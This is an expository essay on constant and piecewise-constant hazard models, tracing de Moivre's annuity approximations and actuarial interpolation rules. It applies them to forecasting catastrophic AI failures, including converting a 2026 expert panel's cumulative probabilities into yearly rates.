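# Constant failure rates over short intervals as a way to forecast catastrophic AI failures, and where the approximation breaks

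## Why de Moivre used a mortality assumption he knew was inexact

A constant failure rate is the simplest model of when something will go wrong. The forecaster assumes that a system's risk of failure is the same at every moment of a month or a year, then picks a rate for the next period. Some forecasters use this model for catastrophic AI failures, in which an AI system causes deaths or damage on a very large scale, mostly because they have nothing better. Such failures are rare, developers replace their systems within months, often before anyone has much experience with them, and there is no table of past failures for estimating the risk of the current system. Pricing life annuities posed a similar but milder problem. In 1725, the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, a French Protestant exile in London, addressed it with an assumption about death that he knew did not quite fit the facts.

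### Hazard, exposure and survival

Suppose an AI system runs for a year. Its hazard is the rate of failure per unit of exposure at a given moment, given that no failure has happened yet. In this example, the hazard is 0.02 per month for the first six months and 0.05 per month for the next six. Exposure is the amount of time, use or attempts over which a failure could have occurred. Here it is twelve months of running, but for a system that does separate jobs it might be ten thousand tasks, and the hazard would then be a rate per task. A hazard that is constant within each interval but can change between intervals is called piecewise-constant, and the point where it changes, here at six months, is called a breakpoint.

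The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over an interval. It comes to 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 for the first half-year, 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 for the second, and 0.42 for the whole year. H is not a probability, and over a long enough interval it will pass 1. To get a probability from it, cut the interval into a large number m of slices that each carry the same small share of the hazard. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − H/m, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/m)^m, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices shrink. The chance of failure in the interval is therefore

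p = 1 − e^(−H).

The survival probability is the chance that the failure has not happened by a given time. In the example it is e^(−0.12), or 88.7 percent, at six months and e^(−0.42), or 65.7 percent, at twelve. The period probability is the chance that the failure happens within a stated period, given that it has not happened before. It is 11.3 percent for the first half-year and 25.9 percent for the second. Adding these gives 37.2 percent, which overstates the risk for the year because the 25.9 percent applies only if the failure has not happened before July. The correct figure is 100 − 65.7 = 34.3 percent. Unlike hazards, period probabilities can't be added across periods, though the difference hardly matters for small risks (an H of 0.01 gives a p of 0.00995).

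### Halley's table and the labour of using it

The buyer of a life annuity pays a lump sum and receives a fixed yearly income for as long as a named person lives. Sellers quoted the price in "years' purchase", the price divided by the yearly payment. A fair price depends heavily on the named person's age. Poitras (2024), in *More on the Origin of Financial Economics*, observes that the British and French governments failed to account accurately for age in their annuities throughout the eighteenth century, long after mathematicians had shown how to do it.

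In *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind* (1693), the astronomer Edmond Halley drew up a table of the number of people alive at each age, with 1,000 in their first year, 567 at 25, 302 at 54 and 20 at 84. He used five years of registers from Breslau in Silesia, which recorded 6,193 births, 5,869 burials and the age of each person who died. Bellhouse (2011), in *A new look at Halley's life table*, calls Halley's table arguably the first life table based on population data. The probability of dying within a given period can be calculated from the table. Of 567 people aged 25, 560 reach 26, so the risk of dying within the year is 7 in 567, or 1.2 percent.

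Halley made the table more regular than the registers it was based on. They recorded only 2 or 3½ deaths a year at certain ages in the middle teens, compared with about 6 at the surrounding ages. Halley thought such dips were due to chance and would disappear with twenty years of registers, so he smoothed the numbers.

To price an annuity from Halley's table, one multiplies the present value of each future year's payment by the chance that the person will be alive to collect it, then adds up the results. For a child of ten, that means more than seventy multiplications. Halley called it "a most laborious Calculation" and printed values only for every fifth year of age, at a single interest rate of 6 percent. By his figures, an annuity on a young life was worth about thirteen times the yearly payment, while the English government was selling annuities for seven times. Annuities on two or three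 lives required a new sum for every combination of ages, and Halley explained the method for these but did not calculate any prices.

### One straight line

As a shortcut, de Moivre assumed equal decrements, meaning that the same number of people from an original group die each year until none are left at age 86. If 36 people are alive at 50, then 35 are alive at 51 and 34 at 52. The number of survivors falls in a straight line, so the hazard rises with age, from 2.8 percent a year at 50 (one death among 36 people) to 10 percent at 76 (one death among the remaining ten).

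The attraction is that the long sum collapses. Write i for the rate of interest, n for the number of years left until 86, and P for the price of n yearly payments that are certain, which any book of interest tables supplied. The annuity is then worth

(1/i) × [1 − (1 + i) × P / n].

For a person of 50 at 5 percent interest, n is 36 and P is 16.5468. The bracket is then 0.5174, and the price is 10.35 years' purchase. The calculation takes one lookup in a printed table and a few lines of arithmetic.

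How much accuracy did this give up? At 6 percent, the rate that Halley used, the two sets of prices compare as follows.

| Age | Halley, from the Breslau table | One straight line to 86 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.78 | 12.30 | −3.8% |
| 30 | 11.72 | 11.61 | −0.9% |
| 40 | 10.57 | 10.70 | +1.2% |
| 50 | 9.21 | 9.49 | +3.0% |
| 60 | 7.60 | 7.83 | +3.0% |
| 70 | 5.32 | 5.51 | +3.6% |

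In *Annuities upon Lives* (1725), de Moivre conceded that a straight line, with equal decrements of life, does "not exactly agree with the Tables", and he recommended it only for calculating annuity prices from age twelve upwards. He made a separate and stronger claim about short periods, writing that the decrements may "without any sensible Error be supposed equal, for any short Interval of Time". By dividing a life into several such intervals, one could therefore price annuities to match any table and any rate of interest.

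De Moivre's idea began with a close look at the Breslau table, as the epidemiologist Major Greenwood shows from de Moivre's preface in *"Laws" of Mortality from the Biological Point of View* (1928). The table starts with 646 people aged 12 and has six deaths a year for ten years. From 54 to 70 it has ten deaths a year. De Moivre first planned to follow the table closely by joining several such runs. Before starting, he tried a single straight line from age 12, expecting its overestimates and underestimates to nearly cancel. The resulting annuity prices were so close to the published ones that he thought joining the runs was unnecessary.

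He was just as practical in choosing 86 as the maximum age. The Breslau table stopped at 84, an older table by the Londoner John Graunt had no survivors past 86, and some Swiss observations also ended at 86. He gave reports of people living to 95 or 100 no more weight than the stories of Parr and Jenkins, who supposedly died at 152 and 167. In any case, few people bought annuities after 70.

Later writers disagreed about whether the shortcut did harm. *Annualrent*, the entry in the 1860 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that contains its article on annuities, says that the prices agreed very well with the true ones between ages 30 and 70, and that the method was very useful when no full tables existed. But it also says the hypothesis probably held the subject back by drawing mathematicians away from better tables and the true law of mortality. Greenwood is kinder, noting that critics who called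 the line a rough approximation were comparing it with tables made two or more generations after de Moivre's death, and that nobody offered a real improvement on it as a "law" until Benjamin Gompertz in the following century. The two judgments are compatible, because Greenwood's concerns what de Moivre could have known, while *Annualrent*'s concerns what his successors neglected because they had a convenient formula.

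### Joining the pieces

Nearly twenty years after the book, de Moivre returned to the intervals and worked them out in full in *A Letter from Mr. Abraham De Moivre* (1744). He wrote it to the mathematician William Jones, who had asked why the book left one of its most curious theorems unproved. De Moivre proved the theorem and also explained how to price an annuity interval by interval.

Its main example is a person of 54 who buys an income that stops at 70, with interest at 5 percent. The Breslau table has 302 people alive at 54 and 142 at 70, with exactly ten deaths in each of the sixteen years. Sixteen certain payments are worth P = 10.8377. An annuity on a life that is sure to end within the sixteen years, and equally likely to end at any point in them, is worth Q = 6.1168. The rule for the limited annuity is

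Q + (142/302) × (P − Q) = 8.3365 years' purchase.

The rule is easier to follow if one sorts the 302 buyers by what will happen to them. The 142 survivors will collect all sixteen payments, so each of their annuities is worth P. The other 160 will die at an even pace, so theirs are worth Q on average. The fair price is the average over the whole group. (The letter has 172 in place of 142 at one point. This is a misprint, since only 142 produces 8.3365.)

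At earlier ages, the number of survivors in the table falls at different rates. Between 49 and 54 it falls from 357 to 302, or eleven deaths a year, and de Moivre valued an annuity for those five years at 4.0374. Between 42 and 49 it falls by ten a year, and he valued an annuity for those seven years at 5.3492. To a buyer aged 49, the annuity that starts at 54 is worth less than 8.3365, because the buyer may not live to 54 and the money comes five years later. Multiplying by 302/357 corrects for the first and dividing by 1.05^5 corrects for the second, which gives 5.5259. Adding 4.0374 gives 9.5633 for the years from 49 to 70. The same corrections for the years from 42 to 49 reduce 9.5633 to 5.7079, and adding 5.3492 gives 11.0571. The years from 70 to 86 add another 0.8.

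The total for a person of 42 was 11.8571 years' purchase. The single straight line in his published tables gave 11.57, so the refinement appeared to raise the price by about 2.5 percent.

The arithmetic in that comparison is wrong. The final piece should be about 0.52, which is 6.1168 multiplied by 142/427 and divided by 1.05^28. The 11.57 also rests on a different payment rule. The letter assumes that the heirs receive the part of the year's income earned up to the moment of death, whereas the published tables assume that they lose it. Recalculating every step under the letter's rule gives about 11.52 for the joined intervals and about 11.77 for the single line. The gap is still only about 2 percent, but the single line now makes the price slightly too high rather than too low. This is consistent with the prices at 6 percent, where the line also gives higher values than the Breslau table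 from age 40 onwards.

### A constant yearly risk for two lives

Equal decrements gave de Moivre an easy formula for annuities on one life but an awkward one for two. For annuities that last only while two people are both alive, he therefore assumed instead that each person's yearly risk of dying stays the same as they age. This is a constant hazard, so the probability of survival falls by the same proportion in each unit of time. He called a person with this constant risk a "fictitious life".

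If one person has a chance x of surviving any given year and the other a chance y, the chance that both are alive after t years is (xy)^t, and the series of payments is worth xy / (1 + i − xy) at interest rate i. In modern terms, the two hazards add. To use the formula, de Moivre took the price of each real life from his straight-line tables and looked for the constant yearly odds of survival that would give the same price. At 5 percent interest, a life worth ten years' purchase corresponds to odds of 21 to 1 on surviving each year.

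This hypothesis was less accurate. For two people aged 40 and 50 at 5 percent interest, de Moivre's rule for joint lives gave 7.62 years' purchase. A year-by-year sum in which both lives follow the straight line gives about 8.24, so his rule was more than 7 percent too low. The rule replaces each person with a fictitious life that has the same annuity price but a constant yearly risk of death. For a person of 40, that constant risk is about 3.2 percent, while the straight-line risk starts at about 2.2 percent and rises with age. The constant risk is therefore too high at first and too low later. These errors cancel for a single life, but an annuity on two joint lives ends at the first death, so the early years count for more and the errors no longer cancel.

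A comparison in the 1725 book seemed to support the constant-risk method. Poitras reports that, for an annuity that continues until both of the same two people are dead, de Moivre obtained 14.53 years' purchase on equal decrements and 14.55 on constant yearly risk. But the formula behind the 14.53 contained an error, which the historian of statistics Anders Hald corrected much later. A year-by-year sum on equal decrements gives about 13.94, so the close agreement had hidden errors in both figures. De Moivre dropped the formula from later editions and eventually admitted that, for many questions about combined lives, the constant-risk method created an error "too considerable to be neglected".

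Others had meanwhile relied on it, including Richard Price, who examined societies that promised pensions to widows and the old in the 1760s and 1770s. According to *Annualrent*, he at first followed de Moivre's rules for two joint lives too closely, ran into difficulties, and concluded that the rules were dangerous as well as useless. With a correct formula that the mathematician Thomas Simpson had published in 1742, Price could show that several of the societies had promised far more than they could pay.

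A forecaster who gives an AI system one failure rate for the year is assuming this constant hazard, not the equal decrements for which de Moivre is known in actuarial textbooks. De Moivre went wrong with constant hazard because he applied it over decades in which the real risk of death rose severalfold. Over a single year of middle age, the two hypotheses would have differed only slightly.

### What the approximation rested on

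The single-life prices held up partly because errors in the mortality assumption have a limited effect on a price. A price averages survival over many years, and discounting reduces the weight of the distant ones, where the straight line was least reliable. The misprint in the letter illustrates this. If 172 people had reached 70 instead of 142, there would have been 130 deaths instead of 160, a drop of 19 percent. The chance of dying between 54 and 70 would have fallen by the same proportion, from 53 percent to 43 percent, but the price of the sixteen-year annuity would have risen by less than 6 percent, from 8.34 to 8.81.

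Someone who asks whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe this year wants the probability itself. When the risk is small, an error in the hazard rate carries over almost in full, so a rate that is twice too high gives a probability about twice too high. An annuity office was also protected by having many customers, since one buyer's long life offset another's early death. De Moivre judged his results by this commercial standard, presenting them as near approximations on which people could do business "without considerable Loss to any party concerned". A catastrophe forecast has no comparable pool of customers over which a misjudged risk can even out.

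De Moivre could also correct the line where it departed from a table. If the deaths in a table sped up at age 49 and slowed again at 54, he fitted a new slope between those ages. New tables soon became available, including Willem Kersseboom's, from registers of Dutch annuitants, and Antoine Deparcieux's, from French annuity lists and the death registers of religious houses. An AI forecaster can also change the rate as often as seems wise, but has no such table to show where to change it and by how much, so extra breakpoints add detail to the forecast without adding information. De Moivre himself wrote that dividing life into intervals would be convenient if there should ever be tables of mortality "intirely to be depended upon".

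Above all, de Moivre could draw on recorded deaths. The 5,869 burials at Breslau were a modest sample from one city, but a Londoner of 54 who wanted an annuity in 1744 was the same kind of creature as the people buried there. Even so, applying one population's mortality to another caused real trouble. Simpson based his annuity tables on London deaths, and because Londoners died so much faster than other people, *Annualrent* judges his prices much too low for general use. A forecaster who applies one AI model's failure rate to its successor makes the same kind of transfer, but with few or no recorded catastrophes for either model, and so has to estimate the rate from tests, lesser incidents or judgement.

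## Two ways to fill in a short interval, and how large their errors are

De Moivre's two assumptions about death are easy to confuse because they give almost the same answers over a short interval. Under equal decrements, the same number of people die each year. A constant hazard means that each survivor's risk of dying stays the same over time. If both start and end with the same number of people, they can differ only in between. The size of that difference, and how far each assumption is from actual mortality, limit how long a period one failure rate can cover.

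### Equal deaths and equal risk

In de Moivre's stretch from age 54 to 70, ten people die each year and the number alive falls from 302 to 142. The risk of dying within the year doubles, from 10/302 (3.3 percent) in the first year to 10/152 (6.6 percent) in the last, because the same ten deaths occur among half as many people.

Under equal decrements, the hazard is 1 divided by the time left until the line reaches zero. At ten deaths a year, the 302 people alive at 54 would all be dead in 30.2 years, so the hazard at 54 is 1/30.2, or 3.3 percent per year. At 70, 14.2 years remain, so the hazard is 1/14.2, or 7.0 percent per year.

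If a constant hazard h reduces the same 302 people to 142 over 16 years, then 302 × e^(−16h) = 142, so h is about 4.7 percent per year. That is higher than the hazard under equal decrements at first and lower later, so more of the 160 deaths come early. After eight years, 222 people are alive under equal decrements and about 207 under a constant hazard.

Over a single year, the two methods give almost the same result. Between ages 54 and 55, the number of people alive falls from 302 to 292. Halfway through the year, 297 people would be alive under equal decrements and 296.96 under a constant hazard. This gap is less than 1/300 of the gap over the 16-year interval.

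Gompertz observed in *On the Nature of the Function Expressive of the Law* (1825) that the numbers living at successive ages show a "near agreement with a geometrical series" over short periods, "whatever the law of mortality may be". In a geometric series each number is the same fraction of the one before, which corresponds to a constant hazard. He added that the intervals must not exceed certain limits.

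Some mortality tables follow such a series over a long span of ages. In Deparcieux's table, 774 people are alive at 25, 694 at 35 and 622 at 45, so 10.3 percent die in the first decade and 10.4 percent in the second. Someone who saw this steady rate over twenty years and carried it forward would have expected about 65 deaths between 45 and 55, but the table has 96.

For longer periods, Gompertz proposed a hazard that grows by the same proportion every year, so it doubles at regular intervals. The fit to a table from Carlisle implies that the hazard doubles about every 24 years between ages 10 and 60.

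### Balducci's rule

Life tables usually give survival only at whole years of age, so actuaries need a rule to estimate the risk for part of a year. Besides equal decrements and constant hazard, they have a third rule, named after Gaetano Balducci, which makes the chance of dying between any moment and the end of the year proportional to the time left. A person with a yearly risk of 10 percent who survives the first half-year then has a 5 percent risk in the second, so the risk in the first half-year must be 5.26 percent to bring the year's total to 10 percent.

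| Rule | Risk in first half-year | Risk in second half-year, for those still alive | Hazard during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decrements | 5.00% | 5.26% | rises from 10.0% to 11.1% |
| Constant hazard | 5.13% | 5.13% | stays at 10.5% |
| Balducci's rule | 5.26% | 5.00% | falls from 11.1% to 10.0% |

The methods' results differ more as the risk rises. The Society of Actuaries' *Experience Study Calculations* (2016) gives an example in which 120 of 1,000 people die in a year. The deaths in the first half-year are 60.0 under equal decrements, 61.9 under a constant hazard and 63.8 under Balducci's rule.

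Balducci's rule implies a hazard that falls during the year, which is odd for ageing adults, but actuaries used it because it simplified counting. If someone joins a mortality study at mid-year, the rule makes their risk for the rest of the year exactly half the yearly risk, so the actuary can count them as half a person-year. Balducci (1920), in *Correspondence*, a letter to a British actuarial journal, showed that one customary way of counting exposure matched this assumption exactly. Hoem (1984), in *A flaw in actuarial exposed-to-risk theory*, objected that actuaries had used a faulty argument to derive their procedures from both equal decrements and Balducci's rule, and that correct reasoning leads to much more complicated formulas.

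### The slope of the hazard matters more than the rule

The choice between these rules makes very little difference to an insurance price. Grigutis, Lukoševičius and Venckevičius (2026), in *Several expressions of the net single premiums*, used Lithuania's 2024 life table to price a policy for a 50-year-old that pays out if the buyer dies between two and nine years after purchase. Per unit insured, the price was 0.0444324 under equal decrements, 0.0444333 under a constant hazard and 0.0444342 under Balducci's rule. They conclude that the yearly survival figures matter much more than the method used to fill in between them.

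A larger error arises when an actuary observes only part of a year and scales the result up to a whole one. McGarry (2017), in *Experience Study Rate Errors*, derived an approximate formula for it. Write q for the yearly risk and Δ for the rise in the hazard over the year, as a fraction of its average. For a study that covers only the second half of the year, the estimated yearly risk is too high by a proportion of about

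- Δ/4 under a constant hazard,
- (Δ − q)/4 under equal decrements,
- (Δ + q)/4 under Balducci's rule.

The table applies this to insured, non-smoking American men.

| Person | Yearly risk (q) | Rise in hazard (Δ) | Error, equal decrements | Error, constant hazard | Error, Balducci's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 | 1.1% | 11% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Aged 90 | 13.7% | 12% | −0.4% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
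| Aged 70, first year of a policy | 0.25% | 61% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The choice of rule makes much difference only at age 90, where the yearly risk is large. For new policyholders, the error is about 15 percent under either rule. Their hazard is low but rises steeply, because insurers select healthy applicants and the effect of that selection wears off. A forecaster who puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at a fraction of a percent would likewise gain almost nothing by refining the rule, but could make a large error by misjudging how fast the hazard is changing.

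McGarry's formula also explains why sources seem to disagree about which rule is best. The Society of Actuaries considers equal decrements at least right in direction for most adult ages, since the hazard rises. Grigutis and colleagues found that a constant hazard was very close to a Gompertz curve between ages 78 and 80. But in their chosen curve, 56 percent of 78-year-olds die within the year, compared with about 4 percent in the Lithuanian table. A constant hazard is more accurate than equal decrements only when the yearly risk is more than twice the yearly percentage rise in the hazard. The hazard in their curve rises 9 percent a year, so the curve easily meets that condition, but ordinary mortality at that age does not.

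### Joining constant rates

In the piecewise-constant model, the survival probability at time t is

S(t) = e^−(λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + …),

where λ₁ is the rate in the first interval, u₁ is the time spent in that interval before t, and so on. For the system whose hazard rises from 0.02 to 0.05 per month after six months, the sum at nine months is 0.12 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.27, and the survival probability is 76.3 percent.

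Statisticians use the model because it assumes very little about the shape of the hazard. With enough intervals it can approximate any hazard, as *Improved computational efficiency and stability when imputing censored covariates* (2024) notes. They have to decide where to put the breakpoints. *A Flexible Partially Linear Single Index Proportional Hazards Regression Model* (2025) suggests either starting with two or three and adding more to see what changes, or placing them so that each interval contains roughly the same number of failures, but neither method helps with a failure that has never happened.

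The model has two other limits that matter for AI. First, it normally assumes that the last rate continues forever, as *Improved computational efficiency and stability when imputing censored covariates* notes, but a forecast usually concerns the time after the last rate anyone could estimate. Second, risk in the model builds up only with time, so crossing a breakpoint adds none. If releasing a new AI system were itself dangerous, a forecaster would need something like the 1958 model in *A Failure Model for Equipments Undergoing Complex Operation*, which has one term for operating time and another for the number of operating cycles.

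### The error inside an interval

Suppose a constant equals the true average hazard over its interval. To bound its error, let L be the length of the interval, c the average hazard, and M the steepest slope of the hazard anywhere in the interval.

Because c is the average of the true hazard over the interval, the forecaster's cumulative hazard at the end of the interval, c × L, equals the true one. The forecast survival probability is therefore exact at both ends, however the hazard varies in between.

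At some time t inside the interval, the forecaster's cumulative hazard is c × t. Let a be the true average hazard before t and b the true average after it. The true cumulative hazard is a × t, and c is the weighted average of a and b, which is [a × t + b × (L − t)] / L. Subtracting one cumulative hazard from the other leaves

gap = (a − b) × t × (L − t) / L.

The difference between a and b has a limit. The midpoints of the two parts are always L/2 apart, so a hazard that changed at its steepest slope throughout would make the two averages differ by M × L/2. A hazard with gentler slopes cannot make them differ by more. The gap is therefore at most M × t × (L − t)/2. This is largest half-way through, where t × (L − t) is L²/4, so

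gap ≤ (L²/8) × M.

Halving the interval divides this limit by four, even if the hazard is just as steep. In de Moivre's sixteen-year stretch, the straight-line hazard is steepest at age 70, where it rises by 0.005 per year each year, so the limit is 256/8 × 0.005, or 0.16. The actual gap after eight years is 0.07, corresponding to the difference between 222 and 207 survivors. For the year from age 54 to 55, the limit is 0.00015.

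### Carrying today's rate forward

The proof uses the interval's true average hazard, which a forecaster rarely knows at the start of the interval. A forecaster can at best estimate the current rate or the rate over some recent period. Using that rate for the time ahead causes a much larger error than treating the hazard as constant within the interval.

Suppose that the hazard of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent per month today and doubles every six months. (The numbers are only for illustration, since nobody can measure the real doubling time.) The forecaster estimates today's rate perfectly and assumes that it will last. Over a horizon of x doubling times, the true cumulative hazard divided by the forecast one is

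(2^x − 1) / (0.693 × x),

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Horizon | True cumulative hazard ÷ forecast | Forecast chance of catastrophe | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 3 months | 1.20 | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| 6 months | 1.44 | 0.60% | 0.86% |
| 1 year | 2.16 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 2.4% | 12% |
| 5 years | 148 | 5.8% | over 99.9% |

The true cumulative hazard is 6 percent higher than the forecast after a month and 20 percent higher after a quarter. It is more than twice the forecast after a year and about 150 times the forecast after five years. The five-year row assumes ten doublings in a row, which raise the hazard to about a thousand times its starting level. Few forecasters would claim that such growth must continue for that long, but a forecaster who uses today's rate for five years is assuming no growth at all.

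By comparison, the shape of the hazard alone would have caused an error of less than half a percentage point in the survival probability at mid-year, and none for the full year. This is the error that would have remained if the forecaster had known the year's true average of 0.216 percent per month.

Whether an interval is short therefore depends on its length relative to the doubling time of the hazard. Over a quarter of a doubling time, the true total exceeds the forecast by about 9 percent. In Gompertz's fit to the Carlisle table, using the rate at the start of a year for the whole year understates the risk by about 1.5 percent. If the hazard instead doubled every six months, it would rise over the year by 139 percent of its average, the measure McGarry uses. McGarry's steepest example is 125 percent, for people who take out a policy at age 90.

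Frequent updates keep the error small. A forecaster who learned the true rate at the start of every month and used it for that month would underestimate each month, and therefore the five-year total, by the same 6 percent. But someone making a five-year forecast today has to guess the later rates.

If the forecaster has some idea of the trend, the rate expected at the middle of the interval is a better choice than the rate at its start. The Society of Actuaries describes a similar approximation, in which actuaries treat the average hazard over a year of age as roughly the hazard at the half-year point. In the doubling example, using the midpoint rate cuts the one-year discrepancy from 116 percent to 8 percent. But the forecaster must then project the rate six months ahead, so an error in the assumed trend enters the forecast.

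Falling hazards produce errors in the other direction. If developers' fixes halved the rate every six months, holding today's rate constant would overstate the cumulative hazard by a factor of 1.8 over a year and about 7 over five years. These errors are smaller than those for a doubling hazard because a falling rate can't go below zero, while a rising one can grow without limit.

### When a constant rate is more than a convenience

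We have reason to expect a nearly constant rate in some systems. Telephone engineers noticed this first. An exchange may serve thousands of subscribers who each call rarely and in their own pattern, but together their calls arrive at random times and at a nearly constant average rate. *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment* (Collins and Huzurbazar, 2014) traces the history of this result. Conny Palm published the first proof in 1943, and Aleksandr Khintchine gave a more rigorous one. In 1960 R. F. Drenick proved the equivalent result for machines, with parts in place of subscribers and failures in place of calls.

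Drenick's machine stops whenever any part fails, and someone replaces the part at once. Each part may wear out, so that its hazard rises steeply with age. But the machine contains parts of many ages. Some become more likely to fail as new parts replace others, so the total hazard hardly changes.

The result is exact only for an infinite number of parts, but Collins and Huzurbazar found in simulations that it can be a good approximation with few. In one simulation, a machine with just ten parts failed in nearly the pattern that a constant hazard produces. Machines whose parts followed a mixture of ageing patterns needed more parts. They also simulated 1,000 sections of pipe in a nuclear power plant, which may have over 40 miles of piping, and again found a pattern close to a constant hazard.

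The mathematics requires the sources of failure to be independent, with none contributing more than a negligible share of the total. Each must have settled into a steady state, and a source that has just failed must be very unlikely to fail again immediately. Drenick's version also requires each source to be repaired as soon as it fails. If a developer runs a million copies of one AI model, do they meet these conditions?

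**Independence** is the most doubtful assumption. The copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training that largely determine a model's behaviour, so an input that makes one copy fail is likely to make others fail too. Collins and Huzurbazar point out that engineers who design reliable machines try to remove any cause that could make several parts fail together. A developer cannot fully do this while every copy runs on the same weights.

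**No dominant source.** If most of the risk from a million copies of a model comes from one flaw in their weights, that flaw is one large source of risk, not a million small ones. The hazard then depends on what happens to the flaw, such as whether people discover how to trigger it, and these changes don't average out across the copies.

Parts that are replaced as they fail may take a long time to reach a steady state, in which failures occur at a constant rate. Suppose a building has 1,000 lamps that each last between nine and eleven years. If an electrician fits them all on the same day, none fail for nine years and then all of them fail within two. The replacements repeat the pattern, and the bursts would still be obvious after a century. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* raises the same objection, noting that equipment often does not last long enough to reach the steady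 state. Weights don't wear out, so the hazard of an AI copy doesn't rise with age. But developers can move all their users to a new model within weeks, and can give every copy new tools or permissions on the same day. Such changes shift the hazard of all the copies together.

After an ordinary failure, an operator can restart the copy, but it still has the same flaw. Correcting the flaw in the weights changes every copy at once and creates a breakpoint. Repair doesn't matter when forecasting a catastrophe, because the forecast concerns the first failure. Drenick also proved a version of the result for the time to first failure, under somewhat different conditions. Away from the steady state, however, Collins and Huzurbazar expect the time to first failure to depend on whichever part fails soonest and to follow a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can rise or fall with time.

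An attacker who finds an input that defeats a model's safeguards can use it again within seconds, on the same copy or on others. Failures of this kind come in clusters, which violates the assumption that failures don't repeat immediately.

The conditions fit everyday errors better. Millions of unrelated users who each occasionally meet a different small fault resemble the subscribers of a telephone exchange. If usage is steady and the model does not change, the total rate of such errors should be nearly constant. Misuse by many unrelated people could also occur at a nearly constant rate until a successful method spreads among them. This reasoning does not justify assuming a constant rate for a catastrophe that arises from one flaw in the model.

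A simpler argument for a constant hazard does not require a large number of parts. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* gives the usual version for electronic components, which is that they do not wear out but random outside shocks may destroy them. Gompertz reasoned similarly about people. If all deaths came from diseases equally likely to strike and kill at any age, he argued, the "intensity of mortality" would be constant. An AI system might face shocks in the form of unusual or hostile inputs. Its hazard would be constant as long as such inputs arrived at a constant rate and the system's ability to handle them did not change. If the number of tasks doubles, the number of shocks per month may double too, while the rate per task stays the same. In that case, it is safer to assume a constant rate per task than a constant rate per month.

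## Turning dated forecasts into yearly rates

Most published forecasts of AI catastrophes give a probability by a certain date, such as 5 percent by 2050. From two such forecasts with different dates, a forecaster can calculate a constant yearly rate for the period between them.

Let F₁ be the probability that the event happens by the earlier date t₁, and F₂ the probability that it happens by the later date t₂. The survival probabilities at those dates are 1 − F₁ and 1 − F₂. A constant hazard λ multiplies survival by e^(−λ(t₂ − t₁)) over the interval, so

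λ = ln[(1 − F₁) / (1 − F₂)] / (t₂ − t₁).

For the first interval, t₁ is the day of the forecast and F₁ is zero. Answers for several dates give a piecewise-constant hazard with a breakpoint at each date. These breakpoints are round years from a questionnaire, so a change in the rate at 2050 doesn't mean that anyone expects something to happen that year.

When the probabilities are small, dividing the difference between two answers by the number of years gives nearly the same yearly rate as the formula, without the logarithm. For a rise from 1 to 5 percent in twenty years, the shortcut gives 0.200 percent a year and the formula gives 0.206. The shortcut amounts to de Moivre's equal decrements, and it fails for large probabilities.

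### The 2026 expert panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asked its standing panel on AI about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period within that period. The experts answered for two scenarios described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

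In the rapid scenario, the median probability is 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050, so survival falls from 0.99 to 0.95 over those twenty years. Dividing ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.0412 by twenty gives a rate of 0.21 percent a year. The first interval lasts 4.6 years, from 30 May 2026, the middle of the survey, to the end of 2030.

| Interval | Slow: median by end of interval | Slow: yearly rate | Rapid: median by end of interval | Rapid: yearly rate |
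|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 0.017% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1% | 0.046% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 2% | 0.020% | 10% | 0.11% |

The institute's main finding is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That holds for the totals by 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. In the rapid scenario, the yearly rate is level until 2050 and then halves, which is hard to see in the cumulative forecasts of 1, 5 and 10 percent. If the rate had stayed at 0.21 percent, the forecast for 2100 would have been 14 percent. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the experts expect a safer world after 2050, because uncertainty about the true rate can produce the same pattern.

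The rates for the first interval are less certain than the later ones. If "by 2030" meant the start of that year, the first interval would shrink to 3.6 years and its rates would rise to 0.022 and 0.28 percent, but the later rates would stay the same. The definition of the catastrophe also makes the first interval less clear, since a slow disaster could begin before 2030 and pass the 10 percent mark years later. The rapid scenario describes the state of AI in 2030, so nobody can yet know whether its 0.22 percent rate applies to the present year.

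Rounding also affects the yearly rates. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one year of a large forecasting tournament, more than half of the forecasters chose multiples of 5 or 10 percent at least nine times in ten. If the panel's median for 2100 had been 8 percent instead of 10 percent, the last rate would have been 0.06 percent, and at 12 percent it would have been 0.15 percent.

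### A smaller and likelier disaster

The panel also estimated the probability that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) at 70 percent, and members of the public at 35 percent. If such an event does occur, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2035.

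The conditional answers must be multiplied by 62 percent before they go into the formula. A quarter then becomes 15.5 percent by the end of 2031, and half becomes 31 percent by the end of 2035. The experts' yearly rates are 3.0 percent until 2031, 5.1 percent from 2031 to 2035 and 4.0 percent from 2035 to 2050. For superforecasters they are 3.4, 6.0 and 5.2 percent. The shortcut fails badly between 2035 and 2050, when the experts' probability rises by 31 points in fifteen years, or 2.1 points a year. That is about half the true hazard of 4.0 percent, because almost a third of the cases have already had their disaster by 2035.

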